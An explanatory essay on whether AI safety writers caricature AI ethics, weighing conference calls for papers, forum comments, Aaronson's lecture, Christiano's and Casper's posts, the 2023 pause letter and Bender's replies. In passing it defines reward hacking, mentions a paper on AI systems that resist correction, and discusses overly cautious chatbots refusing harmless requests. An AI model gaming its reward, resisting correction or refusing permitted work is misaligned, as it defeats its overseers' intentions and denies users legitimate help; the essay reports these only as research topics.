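# Do AI safety writers caricature AI ethics? The charge and the evidence

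## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI ethics and AI safety are neighboring research communities that both study how artificial intelligence can do harm. Many AI ethics scholars say that AI safety writers describe AI ethics as little more than bias metrics and offensive chatbot outputs, and leave out the field's work on labor, surveillance, environmental cost, corporate power and accountability. If they are right, anyone who knows AI ethics mainly through safety writing misunderstands it.

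The charge of caricature concerns how AI safety writers describe AI ethics, and it often comes with a complaint about their priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for instance, criticizes a framing that makes superintelligence a more urgent question than democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. A safety writer could describe AI ethics accurately and still think its concerns less pressing than the control of advanced AI. Readers can use published papers to check whether the description is accurate, but not to decide whose priorities are right.

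### The two communities

AI ethics is research on the social, moral and political effects of AI systems. Its two main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), though scholars also publish in law, philosophy, sociology and human-computer interaction. FAccT grew out of a machine learning workshop. According to its January 2018 press release, the organizers wanted to bring that technical community together with social scientists, lawyers and policy scholars. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the field's roots to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other.

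The organizers of both conferences define their subject much more broadly than bias. FAccT's home page describes research challenges that "are not limited to technological solutions regarding potential bias" and include economic incentives and the distribution of power. Algorithmic fairness and bias is one of 36 topics in the call for papers for FAccT's 2027 meeting, which also lists labor, environmental impacts and inequality. The call for papers for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026) includes worker surveillance, climate impacts and accountability across AI supply chains. Calls for papers show what organizers hope to receive, which may differ from what researchers submit.

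AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI, with much attention to catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field.

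Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A researcher comparing the two fields can download two sets of conference proceedings to get a list of AI ethics papers, but must decide whom to include in a list of AI safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, built their safety list from an earlier literature review and the output of 35 laboratories and other organizations, plus some individual authors.

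AI safety and AI ethics have had overlapping membership from the start. The sponsors of the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES, 2018) included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two organizations concerned with catastrophic risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warnings about uncontrolled AI, sat on the program committee. The opening panel dealt with superhuman intelligence. The next morning had an hour on value alignment, including a paper on AI systems that resist correction, and then an hour on bias and fairness. More recently, Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of authors with at least two papers in their collection had a mixed record of ethics and safety work. But their test is loose, because they matched papers against lists of ethics and safety keywords and a single match from the other list is enough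 to make a record mixed.

Scholars also contest both labels. Bristow and colleagues point out that concern for the distant future is itself a position in ethics, and that biased policing is a safety matter for the people it affects. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson call the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. The linguist Emily Bender, in an essay that OODA Loop reprinted, rejects the idea of a "schism" between the two groups as ahistorical. From the safety side, the mathematician Olle Häggström sees mostly a difference of emphasis. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he counts privacy and energy use among the concerns of AI ethics.

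Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, should count as AI safety. They concede that many safety researchers and organizations reserve the term for work on catastrophes from future systems. They also note that questions about who may legitimately hold power over others do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so even their broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics.

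### What a bias metric measures

A bias metric, or fairness metric, is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay and 40 would default, while in group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The system makes mistakes equally often in both groups, refusing 10% of the people who would repay and approving 10% of those who would default.

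One common metric, demographic parity, compares approval rates. Another, equalized odds, compares the two error rates. The table shows both metrics for the original system and for an adjusted one, in which the bank approves 24 more people from group B to equalize approval rates.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: applicants approved | 58 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 24 points |
| Original: repayers refused | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | none |
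| Original: defaulters approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | none |
| Adjusted: applicants approved | 58 of 100 | 58 of 100 | none |
| Adjusted: repayers refused | 6 of 60 (10%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 10 points |
| Adjusted: defaulters approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 30 points |

The original system is fair by equalized odds but unfair by demographic parity, and the adjustment reverses both results. If *r* is the share of a group that would repay, *m* the share of repayers the system refuses and *f* the share of defaulters it approves, the approval rate is *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*. When *m* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is the difference in *r* multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*), here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Better engineering does not remove the conflict, since a system that never made a mistake would have a gap of 30 points. With equal error rates, the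 gap disappears only if the groups repay equally often or if the system approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless.

So someone has to choose between the metrics, on grounds other than the numbers. The choice depends on why fewer people in group B would repay (lower wages, perhaps, or worse loan terms), who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and whether the bank should use such a system at all. Research that starts from a metric can therefore end up studying the institution that uses it. FAccT gave two best paper awards in 2018, one to a mathematical paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and one to a case study of an algorithm that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A program chair praised the case study for combining statistical assessment with social context.

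### Offensive outputs

Offensive outputs are insulting, hateful or toxic text or images that a model produces. Language models can produce them because they learn from enormous collections of text, some of it hateful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarize a list of seven categories of AI harm, which include toxicity, economic harms and environmental harms.

Companies intervene at several points. Before training, developers can remove hateful passages from the data. Afterward they train the model further on examples of acceptable replies. They may also have people or another model compare replies, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to provoke bad behavior. Once the model is in public use, filters can screen what users type and what the model returns.

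Developers use much the same methods to stop a chatbot from telling off-color jokes as they do to stop it from explaining how to make dangerous chemicals, which is clearly a safety concern. A chatbot's refusal to tell such a joke thus results from a company's choices about its product and is poor evidence of what ethics scholars study.

### Four ways a description can mislead

A caricature misleads its readers, and it can do so in at least four ways. The examples below are invented.

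| Fault | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "AI ethics studies biased algorithms and rude chatbots." | A substantial body of ethics research on something else, such as the working conditions of people who label data |
| Wrong proportion | "Nearly all AI ethics papers are about bias, apart from a few on privacy." | Counts of topics across a defined set of papers |
| Misreading | "That hotline study only compares error rates." | The text of the study, if it also examines how the agency makes decisions |
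| Misattribution | "AI ethicists made the chatbot refuse my joke." | Company documents or author lists that show who did the work |

Every short description leaves something out, so an omission is a fault only when the missing work is substantial and the wording presents the rest as the whole field. A writer who mentions "issues such as bias", for example, has not claimed to give a full list.

The same tests apply to descriptions of AI safety. "AI safety is about human extinction" can also be charged with omission, because *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh pair the two simplifications: that AI ethics reduces to algorithmic fairness, and that safety researchers all hold a strong form of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily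 in present decisions.

There is also some doubt about what the caricature of AI ethics contains. Bristow and colleagues say that people often take "ethics" to mean "a mere list of issues in AI models", which matches the charge. But they also describe a stereotype of the ethics camp in public debate that includes power imbalances, mistreatment of workers and environmental sustainability. A stereotype can therefore be unflattering and still cover most of the field's topics. Whether safety writers commit any of the four faults depends on what they wrote.

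### The commonest topic and the whole field

Bias can be the biggest topic in AI ethics and still be the subject of a minority of its papers, so safety writers can't defend describing the field as being about bias just by pointing out that bias is its biggest topic. If 30 of 100 papers deal with bias and the other 70 are spread evenly over ten other topics, bias is more than four times as common as any other topic, but the description is wrong about most of the papers. Similarly, the largest of six broad focus areas accounts for 115 of this year's 325 conference papers, according to FAccT (2026).

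Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that bias was the most common specific risk in AI ethics papers, and they describe the research as heavily skewed toward discrimination, exclusion and toxicity. But they needed 60 specific risk categories to classify it, and each paper could have up to three. A study of biased hiring software, for example, might count toward both bias and workplace management. Counting it only as bias would make the field look narrower than it is.

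The choice of papers affects the answer too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the titles and abstracts of papers from FAccT and AIES, and they acknowledge that this leaves out ethics research published in law, philosophy and other venues. Because FAccT has "fairness" in its name, it may well attract more work on bias than other venues do.

### From 2018 to 2026

AIES first met in New Orleans on February 1–3, 2018. FAccT, which was called FAT* until 2020, first met in New York on February 23 and 24, 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. Both conferences were small, and *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025) describes their subject as niche at the time. AIES accepted 238 papers in 2025.

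After several years of tension, the dispute between the AI safety and AI ethics communities became public over an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

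Large quantitative comparisons came later. In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. In March 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used 3,550 papers to compare what the two communities write about.

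## What safety writers say AI ethics is

Some safety writers equate AI ethics with bias or offensive speech, and ethics scholars who speak of caricature mean statements of this kind. Other safety writers complain that companies use the words "safety" and "alignment" for making chatbots inoffensive. Still others list a wide range of ethics topics, or accept that the field is that wide but rank its concerns below the risk of catastrophe.

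A quotation can prove that someone described AI ethics in a certain way, but not how often safety writers do so, because a reader who looks for crude descriptions will find some whether they are typical or rare. To measure how common they are, a researcher would have to sample safety writing by a fixed rule and sort every description of AI ethics in the sample. Häggström relied on conversations and reading, and Bristow and colleagues gathered examples from articles, open letters and social media, but neither account includes a count.

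### Descriptions that stop at bias and offensive speech

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained AI safety to an effective altruism club at the University of Texas at Austin. He was on leave at OpenAI and had worked on the subject for five months. In the transcript, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he tells the students that AI ethics means "you're mainly worried about current AIs being racist or things like that." He explains how a language model picks up prejudice from its training text, then discusses the filters that OpenAI used against hate speech, bad medical advice and advocacy of violence. A student could easily have left thinking that ethics scholars work on such filters.

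Aaronson said that ethics people also worry that "greedy capitalist enterprises" will misuse machine learning to get even richer. That is a flippant way to describe research on corporate power, but it covers more than bias. He had warned the students that he was about to "oversimplify radically," and his description of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, was equally rough. Alignment people, he said, believe that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Aaronson himself wanted one scientific field that would cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative.

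The lecture also touches on labor. Aaronson wondered how much work would remain for contract artists now that image models could win art contests, and said he would probably not urge his own children to go into commercial drawing. He took the problem seriously but left it out when he described what AI ethics people worry about, even though labor is among the topics FAccT invites papers on.

Cruder versions turn up on web forums, where the writers are often anonymous and speak only for themselves. On LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, the post *AI ethics vs AI alignment* offers a "handy guide" to the difference between the two fields. One reader commented with a set of joke definitions, in which AI ethics is the attempt to build a system that would "not embarrass itself" at a middling San Francisco dinner party. The same reader also mocked alignment, defining it as "Advancing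 capabilities while feeling vaguely guilty about it." The jokes suggest that the reader expected a LessWrong audience to recognize the stereotype of ethics as a concern with manners.

Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum are less playful. Under a post by the safety researcher Stephen Casper, one commenter recommends that people who work on existential risk keep their distance from "AI bias people," arguing that the engineers who build AI regard most people working on near-term harms as "annoying scolds and culture warriors." Another refers to "intellectually weak concerns about 'AI bias'". These commenters treat bias as the whole agenda of the people they dislike, which is what ethics scholars complain about. They were also disagreeing with Casper, who wanted the two communities to become allies.

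One of the bluntest reductions of AI ethics comes from a critic of AI safety. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which a LessWrong user recommended to the forum as a serious outside critique, attacks the campaign to slow AI development. In passing, it also dismisses people who worry about misinformation and algorithmic bias, claiming that in practice they want chatbots "censored to prevent them from saying anything politically inconvenient." The essay isn't evidence of what safety writers think, but it shows that people with no loyalty to AI safety also reduce AI ethics to censorship, so safety writers may be repeating this view rather than inventing it.

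Descriptions also lose detail as one writer summarizes another. In 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, about the division between researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones. She thought the field would be much healthier without that division. The Royal Australian Air Force later published a short summary of the article, in which AI ethics research has two branches, "bias and alignment." According to the summary, bias concerns racist or sexist exclusions, and alignment concerns how AI might manage "human-based systems," which is not what alignment means. The summary garbles both fields, though its writer doesn't appear to favor either. Some caricature probably arises this way, when people who know neither field well condense what others have written.

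### Christiano, Casper and the inoffensive chatbot

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentioned offensive outputs for a different reason in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, a widely read post he published on December 13, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He accepted that researchers can apply alignment techniques to existing systems, and that such experiments may eventually help prevent an AI takeover. But he worried about what companies would do with the same techniques.

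If a company uses alignment techniques to make a chatbot extremely cautious and then presents it as a triumph of alignment, customers who find it irritating may conclude that alignment is just "making AI systems inoffensive." They may then turn against all alignment research, including work meant to keep powerful systems under control.

The argument in Christiano's post involves only companies and their irritated customers. Christiano attributes no view to ethics scholars and doesn't blame them for cautious chatbots, so a critic who cites the post as a caricature of AI ethics has mistaken its target. Christiano expects outsiders to judge an entire research field by the behavior of a commercial product, and this fear is close to the ethics scholars' own grievance.

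Casper answered with what he called "a reply but not an objection." He had no quarrel with Christiano's prediction about a backlash. He did reject the idea that work on existential safety has little to do with present-day applications, and he named eight areas where the two meet:

- self-driving cars
- recommender systems
- search engines
- AI weapons
- cybersecurity
- unemployment
- bias, fairness and justice
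- misuse of text and image generators

Casper gave three reasons for safety researchers to care about these problems. People who want to do good should care about them for their own sake, as they care about health or animal welfare. Work on them also produces tools and laws that may be useful later, when the stakes are higher. Making self-driving cars reliable, for instance, requires methods for detecting unusual situations. Finally, safety researchers need allies, and they lose them when they dismiss other people's work.

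Casper's writing on discrimination is relevant to whether safety writers treat bias research as mere measurement, because he presents bias as a problem for courts and regulators and mentions no metrics. He argued that to reduce the harm from discriminatory AI, countries need laws and precedents that define harm and give victims some recourse. His interest was partly strategic, because he hoped that extensive rules and audits would also slow the release of dangerous systems. Ethics scholars might not share that motive, but they would recognize his account of the problem.

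The list of eight includes unemployment but not the working conditions of people who label data. It also omits surveillance, environmental harm and corporate power. However, Casper offered the items as examples of near-term applications, not as a definition of AI ethics.

Casper's account of his own community is more damaging than the gaps. He reported several recent conversations with people outside the safety community who sympathized with its aims but felt dismissed by it. He thought that some of the bad press about AI safety might result from "active or tacit dismissal" of near-term work, and he considered this a much larger cause of backlash than inoffensive chatbots. A few conversations are weak evidence, but his account carries more weight because he was criticizing his own side. He described a failure to take ethics work seriously, which can happen whether or not people misunderstand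 what the work is about.

### The quarrel over the word "safety"

Some safety writers, unhappy with how loosely other people used "safety" and "alignment," adopted the facetious term "AI notkilleveryoneism" for their own concern, stopping AI from exterminating humanity. The term was in use by March 2023, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a technical post about "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)," treating the two as synonyms (MIRI, 2023). *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* credits Yudkowsky with coining it as a label that nobody else would want to take over.

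AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a glossary for newcomers, says that Yudkowsky and others felt older terms kept drifting toward smaller risks. It illustrates this with a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal at a hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

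In this example, unemployment is the smaller risk that displaces extinction. So people who prefer "notkilleveryoneism" want to separate extinction from every lesser harm, including harms to workers. Readers can infer a good deal about these people's priorities from the term, but not that they believe AI ethics is about bias.

Writers disagree about whether ethics scholars took the word "safety" from the people who first used it. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people worried about extinction called themselves AI safety advocates until groups with smaller concerns "co-opted" the name. David Krueger, who was a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, gives a different account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Krueger writes that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their cause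 look more legitimate, and that they deliberately chose a term broad enough to also cover self-driving car crashes.

Alondra Nelson, a scholar of technology and society, gave a third history of the term in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, a journalist's column published by Semafor in March 2024. Nelson said that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. By this account, the term was always broad, and the recent change is an attempt to narrow it. Nelson and Krueger disagree about where the term came from, but neither supports the story of a takeover. Krueger's version deserves particular weight because Krueger is a longtime member of the community whose tactic it describes.

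The Semafor column is a good example of the complaint about labels. It argues that the people who guard against nuclear war and bioweapons probably shouldn't also make image generators "reflect ethnic diversity," because combining the two jobs drags catastrophic risk into a toxic political argument. The column is about how companies and governments divide work, and it attributes nothing to ethics scholars.

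Krueger writes that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first alignment and safety efforts on language models. If so, people who thought of themselves as working on alignment may be partly responsible for the over-careful chatbots that annoy users, which complicates any attempt to blame AI ethicists. Krueger also says that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association of safety with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

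This gives safety writers a motive to stress how different they are. Krueger jokes that future historians will struggle to follow the argument. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, mistake safety people for ethicists, and ethicists mistake them for accelerationists. A writer tired of this confusion may reach for the simplest contrast, such as "they worry about rude chatbots, we worry about extinction." The commenter who urged safety people to separate themselves from "AI bias people" openly recommended the contrast as a way to win over engineers.

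### Descriptions with a wider range

Reference works and longer essays are more generous to AI ethics. The AISafety.info glossary describes it as the project of making sure people design and use AI systems ethically. The entry lists concerns such as bias against marginalized groups, poor treatment of the crowd workers who help train AI, environmental impacts, and artists losing their livelihoods to generative models. It gives fairness, accountability and transparency as the guiding principles. The site exists to explain existential risk, and this is one of the first descriptions of AI ethics that a newcomer to AI safety might read.

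Häggström, whose sympathies lie mainly with AI safety, gives a different list: bias and its effect on social justice; deepfakes and the threat they pose to democracy; intellectual property; privacy; and the energy use and carbon footprint of AI systems. Krueger says only that ethics covers "things like Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency," which is little more than FAccT's name.

The table shows which of these descriptions mention the five topics that safety writers allegedly leave out. It includes the textbook definition in *Definitions*, by the French AI safety center CeSIA, and the popular stereotype of AI ethics that Bristow and colleagues recorded. A "yes" means that the description mentions the topic at all.

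| Description | Labor | Surveillance | Environment | Corporate power | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | no | no | no | yes ("greedy" companies) | no |
| AISafety.info | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Häggström | no | only as privacy | yes | no | no |
| Krueger | no | no | no | no | yes |
| CeSIA | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stereotype in Bristow and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes (power imbalances) | yes |

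None of the six covers all five topics, and surveillance is covered least. A reader of AISafety.info would not learn that ethics scholars study face recognition or the monitoring of workers. But every topic appears in at least one of the six, and most of these writers were defining the field in a few lines while discussing something else. Häggström's "e.g." shows that he was choosing examples. Of the five safety writers and groups in the table, only Aaronson comes close to presenting part of the field as the whole.

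CeSIA's textbook has five noes in the table because its definition of AI ethics is broad enough to cover every topic there without naming any. It describes AI ethics as the study of the moral principles and social implications of AI, including possible rights for AI systems and the upheavals that AI may cause, and it mentions fairness, human dignity and the well-being of society. The chapter then says it will mostly not deal with AI ethics. It doesn't give readers a false picture of the field, but it tells them very little about the field's research.

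Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, proposed a similarly general definition, which a former colleague passed on in a blog post, Rosie (2021). He defined AI ethics as the principles that AI developers and systems should follow, and AI governance as identifying and enforcing norms for them. Neither definition mentions bias. But Critch's scheme would classify much of what FAccT and AIES publish as governance rather than ethics, since research on how to hold a company to account is research on enforcement.

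AISafety.info draws a similar line, with a clearer consequence. Its governance entry covers institutions and norms only as means of "preventing disastrous outcomes from AI." A study of how a city buys policing software fits badly there, and the ethics entry doesn't mention such work either. Research on institutions can therefore be left out of both entries, though each is reasonable by itself. A newcomer would get too narrow an idea of AI ethics from this glossary, even though its editors didn't mean to belittle the field.

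Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a philosophical distinction that helps explain this sorting. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are using, and its operative concept is the one that guides how they apply a word. Safety researchers may well define AI safety as preventing harm from AI, but they may still leave out topics that interest FAccT scholars, such as algorithmic bias and misinformation, when they decide what to call safety research. AISafety.info is unusually open about this gap. Its editors define safety as preventing harm from AI, then say that on their site the term refers to existential risks.

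At least one recent textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks 2025, CRC Press), tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Its title names both, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* page presents it as an overview of AI risks.

### Ranking ethics below catastrophe

Some writers grant that the harms ethics scholars study are real but say that others are worse. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the best-known voices on AI risk. Hinton considers bias and discrimination a less serious threat than the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans as the "apex intelligence," but he adds that they are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently."

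Hinton's statement is respectful, and it compares two dangers rather than defining a field. The two dangers are extinction and bias, though, and he doesn't mention labor, surveillance or corporate power. No single comparison of this kind is a caricature, but readers who meet many of them may come to overestimate how much of AI ethics is about bias.

A reader of Piper's article ranked the fields on other grounds, arguing in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI ethics "solves bounded problems," whereas alignment has no clear solution and no limit on how badly things could go. The claim concerns the size of the problems, and it would apply to research on carbon emissions or working conditions as much as to research on bias. An ethics scholar could reject it without accusing the reader of misdescribing the field.

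Häggström reports that safety people "pretty much never express annoyance" to him about ethics scholars' work, but are annoyed at being told that talk of AI safety is harmful and ought to stop. He concluded from his reading that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics scholars, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. The exceptions he mentions are comparisons like Hinton's and an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky.

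Häggström was describing his own conversations, and people may be more polite to a mathematician who teaches AI ethics than they are on a forum. Casper's conversations left him with nearly the opposite impression. Both can be right, because Häggström was looking for hostility and Casper noticed indifference. Neither impression is much evidence of how accurately safety writers understand AI ethics, since someone who bears ethics scholars no ill will, and has never asked them to be quiet, may still have only a vague idea of what they do.

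### The stereotypes on both sides

Bristow and colleagues described the stereotypes of AI safety and AI ethics to debunk them, and said they endorsed neither stereotype. The stereotype of AI safety is that people in the field care mainly about extinction, treat the problem as a technical one, believe the excitement about recent AI progress and are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. The stereotype of AI ethics is that people in the field care mainly about social harms, trace them to prejudice and unequal institutions, reject the excitement as hype and hold developers responsible for what they build.

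The ethics stereotype also includes power imbalances, mistreatment of workers and environmental damage, which suggests that these concerns are fairly widely known. This is evidence against the strongest form of the charge, that the field's critics know nothing of it beyond metrics and offensive outputs. But Bristow and colleagues were describing public debate in general, which includes ethics scholars and journalists as well as safety writers. The scholars' own articles and interviews may have added the broader concerns to the stereotype.

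In the stereotype, AI ethicists also see bias as a symptom of structural inequality. People who hold this stereotype may exaggerate how political AI ethics is, but they are unlikely to reduce it to metrics for defects in models. Aaronson's lecture has a trace of this political stereotype too, where he says that AI ethics people are "almost all on the political left."

Bristow and colleagues support a milder form of the charge when they remark that people often take "ethics" to be a mere list of issues. They object that the list fails to reflect the breadth of moral philosophy and of its applications to technology. Ethics scholars who make the charge of caricature usually object instead that such lists leave out workers, police departments and corporations. A safety writer could answer one criticism but not the other, for instance by adding labor and energy use to the list without discussing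 why they matter or who should decide about them.

Bristow and colleagues also cataloged each side's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers report that safety people have dismissed their concerns as arguments about status, as politically one-sided "pet issues," or as less serious than extinction. Safety researchers object that ethics scholars dismiss catastrophic risk without good arguments, call it a fetish or a religion, and wrongly accuse safety researchers of following a corrupt ideology. They also fear that working only on the harms ethics scholars study would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The safety researchers' complaints concern how ethics scholars treat AI safety and which problems come first, and do not include the charge that ethics scholars study only bias.

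## The ethics scholars' reply

Ethics scholars have answered AI safety writers in open letters, magazine articles, a scientific journal and, recently, an encyclopedia. They often object that safety advocates ignore harms that are already happening, or draw money and political attention away from them. They seldom quote a safety writer's description of AI ethics and correct it. Safety advocates could do everything the scholars object to and still describe AI ethics accurately, so the charge of caricature depends on narrower complaints, which different people make.

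Emily Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" complain of omission, and Bender also complains that people misread her work. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, complains of misattribution. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling the field's concerns "near-term" can belittle the people who hold them.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

None of these scholars lays out the whole argument, but its main steps fit in four lines:

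1. A description of a research field is misleading if it presents a few topics as the whole field and leaves out a substantial part of the rest. (A standard of judgment, not an empirical claim.)
2. Research on labor, surveillance, environmental cost, corporate power and accountability is a substantial part of AI ethics. (Empirical.)
3. AI safety writers commonly describe AI ethics as the study of bias metrics and offensive outputs. (Empirical.)
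4. Therefore, AI safety writers commonly describe AI ethics in a misleading way. (Conclusion.)

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Researchers can test the claim about labor, surveillance and the other topics by counting and reading papers, though they must decide how much is "substantial." The claim about what safety writers commonly say is harder to support without a fair sample of their descriptions.

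Safety writers can reasonably answer that critics may be quoting weak opponents, such as anonymous forum commenters, or Aaronson when he had been in the field for five months. They can also point out that a writer who ranks bias below extinction, as Hinton does, hasn't denied that ethics scholars study things other than bias.

Yudkowsky, however, is a serious opponent. In March 2024 he told Semafor that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having "AIs used by banks make fair loans" are separate projects that need separate names. He also spoke of "the field of AI bias." Fair lending was his only example of a concern other than extinction. But he may have been referring only to people who study bias, and one famous example doesn't show that AI safety writers commonly caricature AI ethics.

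### What the pause letter left out

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on March 31, 2023, three days after the letter appeared. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens by tracing the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy it. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.)

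Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) say the letter ignores three kinds of harm. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* gives the English wording: "worker exploitation and massive data theft," an "explosion of synthetic media" that reproduces oppression and endangers the information people rely on, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people." Gebru and her colleagues want regulators to make companies document their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce. They say the people who should have a voice in these decisions include migrants who face "digital border walls," gig workers, artists, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress disorder while filtering the output of generative systems.

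The reply covers labor, corporate power and accountability but not bias metrics, and its reference to border walls implies surveillance. It omits environmental cost, although the 2021 paper had discussed it. If the field's own advocates can leave out one of the five topics when writing quickly, a gap in a safety writer's short list is weak evidence of ignorance.

The statement is also a little unfair to the letter. It says the letter addresses none of the harms already under way, yet quotes its warning about "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)." A possible reply is that the letter treats these disruptions as still to come. In any case, the letter wasn't a description of AI ethics, and its omissions show what one safety organization considered urgent. Mitchell herself objected to the letter's priorities. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed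 campaign citing their research*, that ignoring "active harms" is "a privilege that some of us don't have."

### A schism that never was

In July 2023, soon after two journalists had asked about an apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, Bender objected to the word in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023). "Schism" implies that the two groups were once united, which Bender denies. According to OODA Loop, the framing also "obscures important research."

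If AI ethics were half of a divided movement against AI risk, people would naturally define it as the half that worries about smaller risks, and they would have no reason to expect research on welfare agencies or on the people who label data. Piper's Vox article, which has "two factions" in its title, uses roughly the framing that Bender dislikes, though Piper hoped the division would end.

The separate origins of FAccT and AI safety mostly support Bender. The mixed program of the first AIES conference shows that the two groups met early, not that they were once a single community. But her own account of the two sides is far from neutral. She describes one as driven by "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and the other as addressing "actual harms."

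Bender's recent work covers all five topics that safety writers allegedly leave out. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026), an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, has separate sections on how AI hides human labor, shifts accountability and centralizes power. The section on power discusses surveillance and the energy and water that data centers use.

One of Bender's examples is Diella, a government chatbot in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister announced that, to prevent corruption, Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide who wins public contracts. Bender argues that software can do this if awarding contracts is purely mechanical, but that if it takes judgment, which she thinks far more likely, elected officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. A bias metric might show whether Diella favors some bidders, but not who should be responsible for the decision.

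In a February 2026 public lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labor. In her slides, she suggested questions to ask about any AI product, such as how the company treated its data workers and whether anyone could use the product for surveillance.

The article and the lecture are good evidence of what a leading ethics scholar considers important. They are weaker evidence about the field, because Bender rejects the term "artificial intelligence" and urges her colleagues to refuse AI tools, and many researchers who publish at FAccT may do neither. But the encyclopedia article surveys other people's research, so its topics aren't hers alone.

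### Misreading, and the word "near-term"

The encyclopedia article also shows how research on bias can become research on institutions. It returns to the child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, the subject of one of FAccT's best papers in 2018. Bender cites work by J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who objects to the data behind such systems. Government records show when parents use public mental health services but not private ones, so a wealthier family can get the same help without adding to its file. Engineers could look for the resulting skew in the scores, but Abdurahman also questions whether an agency should use such files when it decides to separate families.

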